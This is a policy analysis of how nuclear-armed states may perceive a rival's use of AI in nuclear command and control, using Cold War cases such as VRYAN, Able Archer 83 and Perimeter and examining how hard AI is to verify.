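# How rival states may read AI in nuclear command and control, and the effect on strategic stability

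## Nuclear command, AI decision support and strategic stability explained

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures and systems a nuclear-armed state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send orders to its nuclear forces. Nuclear-armed states are beginning to use artificial intelligence in this work, mostly to sort data and prepare choices for human leaders. Rival governments can observe little of what the software does, so they have to guess. Even a wrong guess can lead a government to build more missiles, put its forces on higher alert or act earlier in a crisis.

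No two NC3 systems are alike. The United States has a vast stock of decades-old equipment, while China is adding modern technology to a much simpler base (Hayes, Kampmark and colleagues, *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability*, 2019). The American and Russian systems both serve a single decision-maker, while India and Pakistan give control to bodies chaired by their prime ministers (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, 2025). The American system is the best publicly documented. By some estimates, it has 250 separate parts (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

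Every part of the nuclear command and control system has to meet two conflicting demands, which *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes as the "always/never" requirement. A president's order must always get through, even after an attack has wrecked much of the network, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without that order. Locks and cross-checks help prevent accidental or unauthorized use, but they take time, which makes it harder to ensure that an order always gets through.

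### From sensor to launch order

If Russia fired land-based missiles at the United States, infrared satellites would detect the hot exhaust about one minute after launch, according to Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. Ground radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain would then track the missiles in mid-flight. American procedure calls for both kinds of evidence under a rule called dual phenomenology, which requires two independent sources that work on different physical principles to agree. For example, a glint of sunlight can fool an infrared sensor but gives no radar echo.

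Staff at the command centres judge whether the attack is real and where it is heading, using software that already computes trajectories and impact times. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the next steps. A first conference call assesses the warning data. If the evidence grows stronger, a missile attack conference brings in the President, the defence secretary and senior commanders, and a final conference oversees the sending of orders. The President alone decides. A military aide carries the "football", a case containing prepared war plans, and the President proves his or her identity with codes from a card known as the "biscuit".

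The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and sends it by several routes at once. One route uses aircraft that trail long antennas to transmit at very low radio frequencies, which reach submarines under water. Crews check the message against sealed codes, and two people must act together to carry it out. Bombers can still turn back after takeoff, but land-based missiles cannot be recalled once launched.

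Detection, assessment, briefing, decision and launch must all fit within a missile's flight time. In a separate brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service puts the flight from Russian territory at around 30 minutes, and from a submarine near the American coast at about half that. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts launch at two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-based ones. That leaves 18 to 28 minutes of a 30-minute flight for everything before launch. Estimates of the President's share of that time vary. The Nuclear Threat Initiative brief allows at most twelve minutes, analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service say under ten, and another Nuclear Threat Initiative timeline leaves two or three at best. The estimates probably differ in how long they allow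 for confirming the attack, since nobody disputes the flight time.

The time pressure comes from one option, *launch on warning*, which means launching in response to sensor reports of an attack, before any warhead lands. For example, a president might launch silo-based missiles at minute 20 because satellites and radars agree that an attack is coming. (Some authors call this "launch under attack", but Hays uses that term for waiting to launch until the first detonations.) The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate with whatever survives. The US government deliberately leaves unclear which it would choose.

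Critics of prompt launch point to Cold War false alarms and argue that a president who could not launch quickly would have to wait for better information. Defenders reply that a president with the prompt option can still wait, and would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. The dispute is old. A declassified Carter administration critique, held at the National Security Archive, conceded that a president could decide within minutes but objected that "he shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

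### Where AI could enter, and where the line runs

NC3 has used computers almost from the start. An American air-defence network of the 1950s processed radar data by computer, and the warning satellites of the 1970s detected missile plumes automatically. These older programs follow rules that engineers write. Machine learning, the basis of most current AI, derives its patterns from examples, and few real examples exist for nuclear warning. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, points out that engineers would have to train a warning algorithm on simulated attacks, which raises the risk that a flaw goes unnoticed until a real one.

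The uses under discussion run along the same path from sensor to order.

| Use of AI | What the software does | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance and cybersecurity | Tracks the readiness of forces, finds faults and intrusions, reroutes messages around jammed links | Everything about nuclear use |
| Warning | Separates real missiles from debris, reflections and decoys | Whether an attack is under way |
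| Intelligence fusion | Combines satellite, radar, signals and open-source data into one picture | What the opponent is doing, and why |
| Option planning | Models an opponent's reactions, drafts and compares responses | Which option to take, if any |
| Adaptive targeting | Re-ranks targets as launchers move or new intelligence arrives | Whether to approve the new list |
| Automated launch | Orders nuclear use when preset conditions hold | Nothing, once someone has switched it on |

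*AI decision support* is AI that filters warning data, assesses a situation or drafts options for human decision-makers, without authority to launch. It covers warning, fusion, planning and targeting. *Automated launch* is a system that, once switched on, can order nuclear use with no further human decision. If everyone in the chain of command does nothing, no weapon is launched under decision support, but an automated launch system may still order a launch.

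Automation that operates after the launch decision passes this test. Software in American command centres can compose an authenticated launch message very quickly, but only after a person has decided to launch. Saltini and colleagues state that the automated tools now in the system make no launch decisions.

Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built during the Cold War, comes much closer to the line. Accounts of it conflict, and some doubt that Moscow ever fully deployed it. In most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and then got no reply from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders and fire rockets that broadcast the order to strike. People would still have turned the keys, and in that respect it resembles *predelegation*, in which leaders give subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions. For example, a submarine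 captain might have standing permission to fire if the capital has been destroyed. Perimeter differs in that a machine would have judged whether the conditions held.

The line between support and launch concerns authority, but AI can influence a decision it has no authority to make. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in the information before them, and that some of that information will come from ordinary intelligence and conventional weapons systems, so a president may not know AI had any part in it. A *human in the loop* requirement means that a person must make a specified decision, and its value depends on which decision that is. A rule that covers only the launch order leaves the warning and the list of options to the software. American policy also requires a human in the loop for actions critical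 to "informing" the President's decision.

Even a person with full authority may defer to a machine because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The standard illustration is a Soviet watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, who did not have this bias. In 1983 the Soviet warning system showed an incoming American attack, and Petrov correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors. An officer who trusted the computer more would have passed the alarm upwards. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the bias is likely to be worst when a technology is new and its reputation exceeds its performance; later, users can make the opposite error and distrust a system that has become reliable.

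It is therefore unclear whether decision support gives leaders more time or less. Hays argues that clearer warning data could give people longer to confer, but a government could also use the saved minutes to respond faster.

### What strategic stability means

Nuclear-armed states have to deter major aggression without making a crisis more likely to end in a nuclear war that neither side wanted. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Contemplating Strategic Stability* describes this dilemma for the United States and Russia. A solution is usually called *strategic stability*, but people use the term loosely. Edward Warner, who represented the US defence secretary at the New START arms control talks, counted three meanings, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). In the narrowest, rivals have no incentive to use nuclear weapons first or to build up their nuclear forces. Washington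 and Moscow endorsed much of this in their *Soviet-United States Joint Statement* (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990), where they pledged to seek agreements that would make forces more survivable and "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike".

Broader definitions cover the whole relationship between states. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, for example, defines a situation as stable when countries perceive a steady balance of capabilities and intentions, so that any war would be deliberate. The narrow definition is easier to use because analysts can look for specific reasons states might have to strike first or build up their arsenals.

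*Crisis stability* is the absence of reasons to strike first. If two states each keep all their missiles at a few known bases, whichever fires first could disarm the other. Both therefore have a reason to fire first, and each knows that the other does too. If both move their missiles to submarines that nobody can find, that reason disappears because each now has a *second-strike capability*, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike.

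*Counterforce* attacks threaten that ability by targeting an opponent's nuclear weapons and command systems, for example its missile silos, rather than its cities. *Negotiating Primacy (2025)* recounts that Cold War arms control theorists wanted to limit counterforce weapons and missile defences together, because a first strike that destroyed most of the victim's missiles would leave the defences only a "ragged" retaliation to stop. Shanahan argues that if AI surveillance could reliably locate submarines and mobile launchers, states would lose confidence in their ability to retaliate and feel more pressure to strike first.

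*Arms-race stability* exists when states have no reason to build more or new weapons. A state that is confident its submarines would survive an attack can let a rival add a hundred missiles without responding. If it comes to suspect that the rival can track those submarines, it has a reason to build more of them, more warheads or a new type of weapon. An arms race can start even when neither state is an aggressor, because of the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe. For example, a state may buy a missile shield for protection, but its neighbour sees the shield as a way to strike first and avoid retaliation.

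War can also result from *inadvertent escalation*, in which an act affects the opponent in a way nobody foresaw. American AEHF communications satellites carry nuclear orders, but most of their traffic is conventional. An enemy that jams one to win a conventional battle also cuts a link to the nuclear forces, and Washington could mistake the jamming for the start of a nuclear attack.

### From observation to crisis

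A rival's beliefs about AI can disturb stability only through a sequence of steps. Suppose state A installs software to fuse satellite and radar data, solely to reduce false alarms. In the first step, *observation*, state B learns of the project from budgets, contracts and speeches, but cannot inspect the code. In the second, *interpretation*, B's analysts decide what the software is for. They might accept the stated purpose, or they might conclude that A is learning to find B's mobile launchers, is moving gradually towards machine control of its weapons, or now has a system worth hacking.

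B's *response* depends on which reading its leaders accept. If B fears for its launchers, it may build more of them, keep them on the move, adopt launch on warning or predelegate authority to field commanders. These choices shape *crisis behaviour*. In a confrontation, B's leaders have less time or looser control than before, and A has to interpret what it means when B's launchers leave their garrisons. CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, observes that even routine military preparations can add to the pressure to pre-empt.

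In Shanahan's expert judgement, the mere perception of AI in a rival's nuclear command could be destabilising. Direct evidence is scarce, because the use of AI in nuclear forces is too recent for anyone to have measured its effects on stability. The sequence can also stop at any point. B may never notice the software, may read it correctly, or may be so confident in its submarines that it sees no need to react.

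## How Soviet leaders read American nuclear modernisation in the early 1980s

The Soviet reaction to American modernisation in the early 1980s is the best-documented case of how a nuclear state interpreted changes to a rival's missiles and command system. The United States was making its missiles more accurate and its command system harder to destroy. Some Soviet leaders concluded that the United States wanted to be able to strike first, and Soviet forces cut the time they needed to launch. Historians still disagree about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

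### Why the modernisation looked threatening

In 1980 President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59), which called for plans to strike Soviet leaders and military forces, and for American forces and communications that could last through a prolonged nuclear war. Ronald Reagan's administration then made survivable command links a priority of its build-up. The United States was also developing the land-based MX missile, the submarine-launched Trident D-5 and the medium-range Pershing II, which it began deploying in West Germany in late 1983.

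Washington justified this modernisation as deterrence. A president whose communications will survive an attack has less need to launch quickly, and an enemy has less to gain by attacking those communications. But the same communications would also help a government that planned to start a nuclear war and keep control of it. In October 1980 the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, described PD-59 as a strategy for readying American forces to deliver "a sudden preemptive strike", according to *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board.

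Soviet leaders had particular reason to fear *decapitation*, a strike that prevents retaliation by hitting leaders and command posts. The Board judged that probably no more than three politicians could authorise nuclear use, and that the missiles could not be launched without their unlocking codes. Killing or isolating those few people might therefore have prevented the country from retaliating. They were also old and ill, and three general secretaries died between November 1982 and March 1985.

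The Pershing II made the problem worse by leaving Soviet leaders so little time to respond. By 1983, new radars and satellites had increased Soviet warning of an American land-based missile attack to about 30 minutes. The Soviets calculated that Pershing IIs would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. The Board estimated that Soviet leaders would have at most ten minutes to confer and decide even in an ordinary missile attack, so a Pershing strike could arrive before they had finished. However, the United States put the missile's range at 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow from West Germany, while Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500 kilometres.

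The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), found similar worries in Eastern European archives. Officials there feared that MX and D-5 missiles would destroy most Soviet weapons and command posts, and that Reagan's proposed missile defences would stop any surviving Soviet missiles. Arms control theorists had wanted to limit this combination of counterforce and defence. Miles argues, though, that officials feared a future loss of Soviet second-strike capability more than an attack in 1983.

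### VRYAN: a computer model of the danger

The KGB, the Soviet security and foreign intelligence service, developed a computer model in the mid-1970s to measure the danger and began running it in 1979, according to the Board. The program was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack" (historians often write RYaN). Its database held 40,000 weighted items on military, political and economic strength. Its designers reportedly chose these items by asking what had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the Soviet budget, workforce and natural resources.

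The model fixed total American power at 100 and expressed Soviet power as a share of it.

| Soviet score | Meaning, as the Board reported it |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable safety margin |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| 40 | Critical threshold, below which the Soviet Union would be dangerously inferior |

The model's score was a ratio of Soviet to American power, so it could fall even if Soviet forces stayed the same. If the score was 60 and American power grew by a third, the score would fall to 45. The model did not measure whether Washington wanted a war. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so they treated any large American build-up as a step towards war.

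If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also mentions a Soviet pre-emptive attack within weeks of such a drop, but censors removed the words showing who expected this and how firmly. The Board found no link between the model and military operational plans, and could not determine how much it influenced the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. It suspected that the model appealed to Soviet leaders because it seemed scientific and nearly all of them had trained as engineers.

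In 1981 VRYAN also became the name of a worldwide intelligence campaign. That May, KGB head Yuri Andropov told an agency conference that the new American administration was actively preparing for war. Moscow later ordered its officers in NATO capitals to report every two weeks on signs of an attack, even if they had nothing new. They watched for blood drives, unusual activity at banks and slaughterhouses, and movements of senior officials.

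Many of the officers in London did not believe in the threat, but they sent what Moscow asked for. One forwarded a newspaper story about a local campaign for blood donors, and headquarters praised it as especially interesting. A report on a cruise missile exercise also came from a British newspaper, but it reached Moscow as a top-priority cable. The reports usually lacked context and sources, so they seemed to confirm what headquarters already feared. This led headquarters to demand more reports, in what the Board called a "self-reinforcing cycle".

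The closest parallel to AI decision support is a NATO document that called for better communications in a crisis. KGB headquarters told its London office that this was a "significant sign of preparations" for a sudden nuclear attack. Better communications could have helped NATO leaders avoid a mistake, but analysts took the proposal as evidence of aggression because they already believed NATO was planning to attack.

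Miles doubts that VRYAN mattered much in 1983. East German records describe it as a research project, and a month before the supposed crisis the KGB's foreign intelligence chief told East German colleagues that the "central and fundamental decisions" about it had not been taken. The KGB and its allies did not settle the final list of 292 warning signs until 1986. Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, thought it a waste of time. The Board's figures may partly describe something different, since they concern a model of the balance of power, while the East German papers concern a system for detecting an imminent attack. But the East German papers make it unlikely that a computer warning could have driven Soviet decisions that autumn.

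The VRYAN model is better evidence of how a government interprets its rival's actions than of how modern AI would perform, since Soviet analysts could give it biased reports and then treat the result as objective. It is weak evidence about modern AI because people chose its factors and thresholds.

### Able Archer 83

In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's exercise used new message formats and simulated a move from normal readiness through several alert stages to general alert. The wider autumn manoeuvres were also unusual, and included a radio-silent airlift of 19,000 American soldiers to Europe on 170 flights, according to a 2013 collection by the National Security Archive. A few months later a Soviet General Staff journal complained that NATO's 1983 exercises had been hard to tell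 from real preparations for a large-scale attack.

The Soviet air force reacted more strongly to this exercise than to earlier ones. The Board reported that the air force grounded all flights except intelligence missions from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. It also reported that helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them.

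Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, learned on 5 November that Soviet fighter-bomber units in East Germany were on heightened alert. They had been ordered to arm one squadron in each regiment and keep it ready to take off within 30 minutes. If every regiment complied, at least 108 aircraft would be armed and ready. When the American commander asked whether to raise the alert level of his own forces, Perroots advised waiting.

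Perroots later doubted that advice. In a 1989 memorandum, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* (2021) reproduces, he explained that he had not seen a report that Soviet air units in Poland were preparing for "immediate use of nuclear weapons". He was also disturbed by a Soviet defector's claim that analysts in Moscow had predicted NATO would attack from the same alert stage that Able Archer was simulating. A real American alert, meant as a precaution, might have looked like the start of that attack.

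Jones and Hoffman reported in *Newly released documents shed light on 1983 nuclear war scare with Soviets* (2021) that the fighter-bombers in East Germany were carrying nuclear bombs. Perroots's evidence was less direct. One squadron had asked to leave off its jamming equipment because of a weight and balance problem, and his analysts inferred from this that it was loading weapons it had never carried before.

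### How frightened was Moscow?

The motive for the Soviet alert during Able Archer, a 1983 NATO exercise, is disputed, though the alert itself is not. American intelligence agencies concluded in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no "genuine danger of imminent conflict" and that their talk of war was propaganda. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board judged that the agencies had been too confident. It found that the Soviets were "genuinely worried" by Able Archer, but could not say how deeply.

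Miles makes the fullest case that later writers have exaggerated the danger. The story of a near-war depends heavily on one witness, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain. Researchers have not found the urgent telegram he remembered. Warsaw Pact intelligence services also knew the exercise's script in advance. An East German military report explained that the simulated nuclear escalation served the exercise's aims and did not reflect NATO's real view of world events. A spy for East Germany at NATO headquarters saw no preparations for war.

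The top leadership's behaviour also supports Miles's argument. The Politburo had held an emergency meeting in September after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, but at its first meeting after Able Archer, on 15 November, it discussed only domestic business. Several senior officials later said that news of the exercise had never reached them.

The Petrov incident of 26 September 1983 fits this picture. The satellite system reported a mass launch, but the General Staff at once accepted Petrov's judgement that the alarm was false. (In some popular accounts, Petrov kept the alarm from his superiors, which is hard to reconcile with the General Staff's response.) Miles argues that officers who truly expected an attack would have challenged him. This inference is reasonable but rests on a single alarm.

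One of Miles's arguments is less secure. He dates the end of the Soviet alert to 9 November, just as the exercise reached simulated nuclear use, and reasons that frightened leaders would not have relaxed then. According to the Board, however, aircraft were grounded until the 10th. Many of his witnesses were retired Soviet officials with reason to deny a panic, and the KGB's archives remain largely closed.

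In a reply to Perroots, two American intelligence officials suggested another explanation, that Andropov might have played up the threat to win military support for his rise to power. They added that some analysts thought Moscow had meant Washington to notice the alerts and soften its policy. But the Board found that Soviet commanders ordered many of the measures in secret, which counts against this last idea. The State Department's historians concluded that the motive "remains unclear".

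On balance, the evidence suggests that Soviet leaders had serious long-term fears but were not close to launching a nuclear attack in November 1983. In July 1981, two months after his warning to the KGB conference, Andropov told East Germany's security chief that the Americans were preparing for war but were not willing to start one. He thought they wanted enough superiority to declare "checkmate" without fighting. In January 1984, a White House specialist on the Soviet Union similarly concluded that Soviet leaders were not very nervous about an immediate clash but were very nervous about the balance of power in five to ten years.

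The Board criticised American analysts mainly for settling on a single explanation. It wanted them to estimate how likely each explanation was and how much harm could follow from wrongly rejecting it. Treating the fear as real would have done little harm if Soviet leaders were only pretending, but dismissing real fear could have led NATO to hold a provocative exercise at an especially dangerous time. Even a one-in-five chance that the fear was real might have justified more caution.

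### What the fear left behind, and Perimeter

Fear of a first strike changed Soviet forces whether or not war was near. Before 1980, missile submarines on duty had four hours to prepare for launch. By some point between 1982 and 1985, they could launch within 20 minutes. In 1985 the rocket forces moved their alternate command post east from Smolensk to Orenburg, out of Pershing II range. According to a CIA study that the National Security Archive published in 2025, the Pershing II also gave Moscow a further incentive to strike first if it thought NATO was about to use nuclear weapons.

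Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", addressed decapitation directly. Much of what is public comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who worked on the system, and Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command. In outline, it worked like this:

1. In a crisis, the high command switched the system on, which gave conditional permission to retaliate.
2. Sensors looked for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, using signs such as light, radiation and ground shock.
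3. The system checked its links to the General Staff. If they still worked, the decision stayed with the leadership.
4. If the links were dead and the sensors had detected explosions, launch authority passed to a small crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew fired command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles.

Accounts disagree mainly about the fourth step. In Yarynich's account, the crew made the final decision, and Soviet leaders had considered and rejected a fully automatic version. Other accounts describe a machine that could finish the sequence alone, and only that version would count as automated launch. Most accounts say the system entered service in 1985, too late to have played any part in the events of 1983. Its present condition is uncertain.

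Yarynich thought Perimeter made war less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if Moscow were destroyed. Critics reply that a bunker crew, cut off and under attack, would be poorly placed to correct a mistake. Moscow also kept the system secret, so it could not deter an American strike on the leadership. In 1990 the Board still reported no evidence that authority to launch had passed to the General Staff or to the commanders of the nuclear forces.

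## What a rival can and cannot observe about AI in a nuclear command system

Soviet analysts in 1983 misjudged many things, but they were assessing missiles, which have a number, a location and a range. AI decision support has no such outward features. As of late 2026, a foreign analyst can learn a fair amount about American projects from public sources, but much less about other countries' projects. Even the sources on American projects mostly describe what officials want to buy, and seldom how a program behaves in service.

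### Adoption by country in late 2026

American command centres already use rule-based programs, an old form of AI, to combine data for attack warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarises a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, calls these programs "classic AI". The participants thought the United States was probably also exploring machine learning, but they could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes the present warning systems as semi-automated: they detect and track a possible launch, and human operators interpret it.

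Several newer projects are prototypes or plans. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to filter out false missile tracks based on an object's speed, shape and altitude. According to TechRadar's *America's Minuteman III missiles could reach 80 years*, the Air Force wants a single AI interface for the missiles' maintenance data, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that in August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, told a symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI and autonomous systems while it modernised NC3. His predecessor, General Anthony Cotton, was more specific in a 2025 statement to Congress, quoted by Hays, in which he saw opportunities to move towards "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture". These reports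 do not show that machine learning is already in use anywhere on the path from sensor to launch order.

Specialists differ on how far AI has been integrated into nuclear systems. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. Work continued on areas such as NC3 cybersecurity, but the department was concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions. Three months later the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) described integration as "underway", with AI supporting intelligence analysis, cyber operations, targeting and decision support.

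Both accounts can be right. Scharre and Depp ranked the Pentagon's priorities, while the Nuclear Threat Initiative counted any AI that might influence a nuclear decision, including tools that belong to conventional forces. Its examples, from the wars in Ukraine and Iran, show that the software exists and that armed forces trust it in combat, but not that nuclear planners rely on it. The "back seat" judgement should still give a rival only limited reassurance, because planning and intelligence analysis, where the Pentagon is moving fastest, also inform nuclear decisions.

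In September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was "no evidence" of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems, though the Federation of American Scientists' workshop had found AI already there a few months earlier. A similar difference over definitions explains this, since the workshop counted rule-based programs. Even so, Shanahan's statement is hard to reconcile with Cotton's testimony, in which Cotton expressed at least an interest in direct integration. Shanahan thought indirect integration, through systems next to the nuclear ones, "all but certain".

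For Russia, the firmest public evidence concerns weapons and older automation. Gebara (2026), in a written statement to the US Congress, lists a nuclear-armed autonomous underwater vehicle among the systems Moscow is modernising. Such a vehicle steers itself after launch, so observers can learn little from it about how Russia would decide to launch. They can only guess whether anyone has added machine learning to the older Perimeter system. By early 2025, Russia was the only one of the five long-established nuclear powers that had not made a political statement in favour of human control.

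China made such a statement jointly with the United States in November 2024. The Pentagon's annual reports on Chinese military power describe new warning satellites and radars and preparations to launch on warning. Machine learning would suit such a network, but that does not show China has installed it. Britain and France have joined American statements on human control, but these do not disclose what AI their own systems contain. Shanahan's "no evidence" also covers India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. It carries less weight for North Korea than for the United States, because Pyongyang does not publish its defence contracts or question its generals in open hearings.

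Claims that some state has wired its warning sensors directly to its missiles remain speculation. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop raised the possibility mainly as something governments might wrongly believe about each other.

### What a rival has to work with

Budgets are the easiest evidence to obtain but among the least informative. A foreign analyst can notice a jump in a published total from one year to the next, but cannot tell from it what any piece of software does.

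A rival can learn more from contract documents. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, posted a call for proposals online titled *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, with a deadline of 24 September 2026. The Pentagon wanted AI to merge live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence into one picture of space and missile threats. Results had to reach the screen within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two. The software also had to distinguish objects flying close together, attribute events to particular actors and find "predictive threat behaviors".

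The same call leaves the most important facts open. It does not present the project as nuclear, although missile warning is plainly relevant to nuclear command. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted displays for human operators and direct machine-to-machine links that could drive "automated command-and-control (C2) workflows", but it did not specify which commands. A rival could reasonably connect the project to missile defence, nuclear warning or the hunt for mobile launchers.

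American journalists working from this sort of evidence have already reached different conclusions. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presented the Defense Innovation Unit's project as help for missile-defence crews, who have seconds to judge unclear data and too few interceptors to waste. In June 2026 The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* drew on government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks to argue that AI was moving towards use in "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy missile before it leaves the ground, by cyberattack, sabotage or an air strike. Both writers were reading about their own country in their own language. An intelligence officer in Moscow or Beijing has to interpret the same sort of evidence with less context and more reason to fear what the AI is for.

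Commanders' speeches can also show a rival why a state wants AI, but they are open to different interpretations. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports a speech by Correll at an intelligence conference in Florida. Correll said that the nation that first fully and responsibly harnesses AI for tasks including sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage". Correll also promised that AI would not replace people in key decisions, and admitted that the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in fielding new technology. An analyst could quote the speech as proof of ambition, restraint or backwardness. Commanders also speak to win money from Congress and interest from industry, so a rival has to discount some of what they claim about the promise of AI and the danger of falling behind.

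News about conventional forces makes it even harder for a rival to judge the role of AI in nuclear command. After Tucker (2026) reported on a targeting aid in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, foreign analysts had to ask whether nuclear planners might one day use something similar.

Exercises show behaviour, which is harder to fake than a speech. A rival that intercepts radio traffic can time the gap between a simulated warning and the orders that follow. If the gap shrinks from one year to the next, new software may be the cause, but so may better-trained staff or a simpler scenario. A rival may also mistake an exercise for a real operation, a danger that Able Archer illustrated.

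Espionage could reveal some of what a rival cannot otherwise observe. A spy or a network intruder might obtain the code, a test report or a diagram of which systems exchange data. This information would soon go out of date, and the rival would have to consider whether the owner had planted it. Breaking into a warning network is also risky because technicians who discover an intruder cannot easily tell whether the aim was to read the data or to corrupt it.

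### Why software resists the methods that work for missiles

Arms control between Washington and Moscow depended on counting large objects that are slow to build. New START, which capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, gave every missile an identification number. During the treaty's first nine years, inspectors could visit a base, choose a missile and count the warheads on it. Each side could also check silos and submarine ports by satellite without the other's permission. The treaty expired in February 2026 and has no successor, so even missiles are now harder to count with confidence, though governments could use these methods again.

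Inspecting the equipment would not show a rival how the program running on it behaves. Suppose a warning system gives each object it tracks a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a missile, and alerts the crew at 0.9. An engineer can lower that threshold to 0.6 in a minute. The system will then miss fewer real missiles and raise more false alarms, but the building, antennas and computers will look the same. The Defense Innovation Unit wanted this kind of flexibility, with components that engineers can upgrade separately and tools that automate retraining. An inspector who studied such a system could not be sure that it still behaved the same way a few days later.

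The program's role is equally hard to see. In the same call, the Defense Innovation Unit wanted alerts that could support "analyst-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, or automated workflows". In the first, a person acts on each alert; in the second, a person supervises and can step in; in the third, the alert triggers the next step automatically. The same product can therefore serve as an adviser or as an automatic trigger, a difference that matters greatly to a rival but may depend on only a few of the owner's settings.

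Even with full access to the code, a rival could not fully predict how the system would behave. A machine-learning model consists largely of numbers set during training, and researchers can only partly work out its behaviour from them. An inspector would need to run test cases, including imitations of missiles from the inspector's own country. No owner is likely to allow that, because the results would show which attacks the system fails to recognise.

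Governments may not fully understand their own systems either. According to Shanahan, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems, and no current simulation can capture how the whole enterprise would behave in a real crisis. The participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed American guidance or measures for judging where to use AI. A government could therefore give a rival honest but incorrect answers about its own systems.

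The problem may be smaller than it looks. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that military organisations absorb technology slowly, and that this pace matters more than the pace of invention. A command can obtain a new model overnight, but to depend on it, the command has to rewrite procedures, retrain crews and practise. Those changes take years and leave traces that a rival may detect. Perry World House also notes that the commercial standards and testing practices behind much military AI are partly public, unlike the details of a classified programme.

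Hardware also limits what AI can do. The Federation of American Scientists' participants thought much of the American system was too old to run AI in operations, and a rival that knows this can rule out many alarming possibilities. That reassurance will fade as the United States replaces analog equipment with digital, because engineers can then add functions through software updates. Sensors will remain visible for longer. Astronomers and foreign militaries can track satellites, work out how often they pass over a given road and estimate how long a launcher could move there unseen. No algorithm can track a vehicle while no sensor covers it, though it may produce a good estimate of where the vehicle has gone.

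A rival can often estimate the most that AI might do for an opponent, but it has little means of finding out what the AI actually does.

### Jervis on measures that look alike

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis explained why this matters even between states that want only to be safe. He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage, and on whether a state that arms for defence looks different from one that arms for attack.

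If offensive and defensive equipment look different, a peaceful state can buy purely defensive equipment and its neighbours can recognise it as peaceful. They also get early warning when a state starts buying offensive equipment, and they can agree to ban it. If the two kinds look the same, peaceful states and aggressors make identical purchases, so neighbours learn nothing about intent from them and have to prepare for the worse case. Jervis thought the most dangerous combination was one in which attack has the advantage and nobody can tell offensive equipment from defensive, because a state that waits for proof of hostile intent may wait too long.

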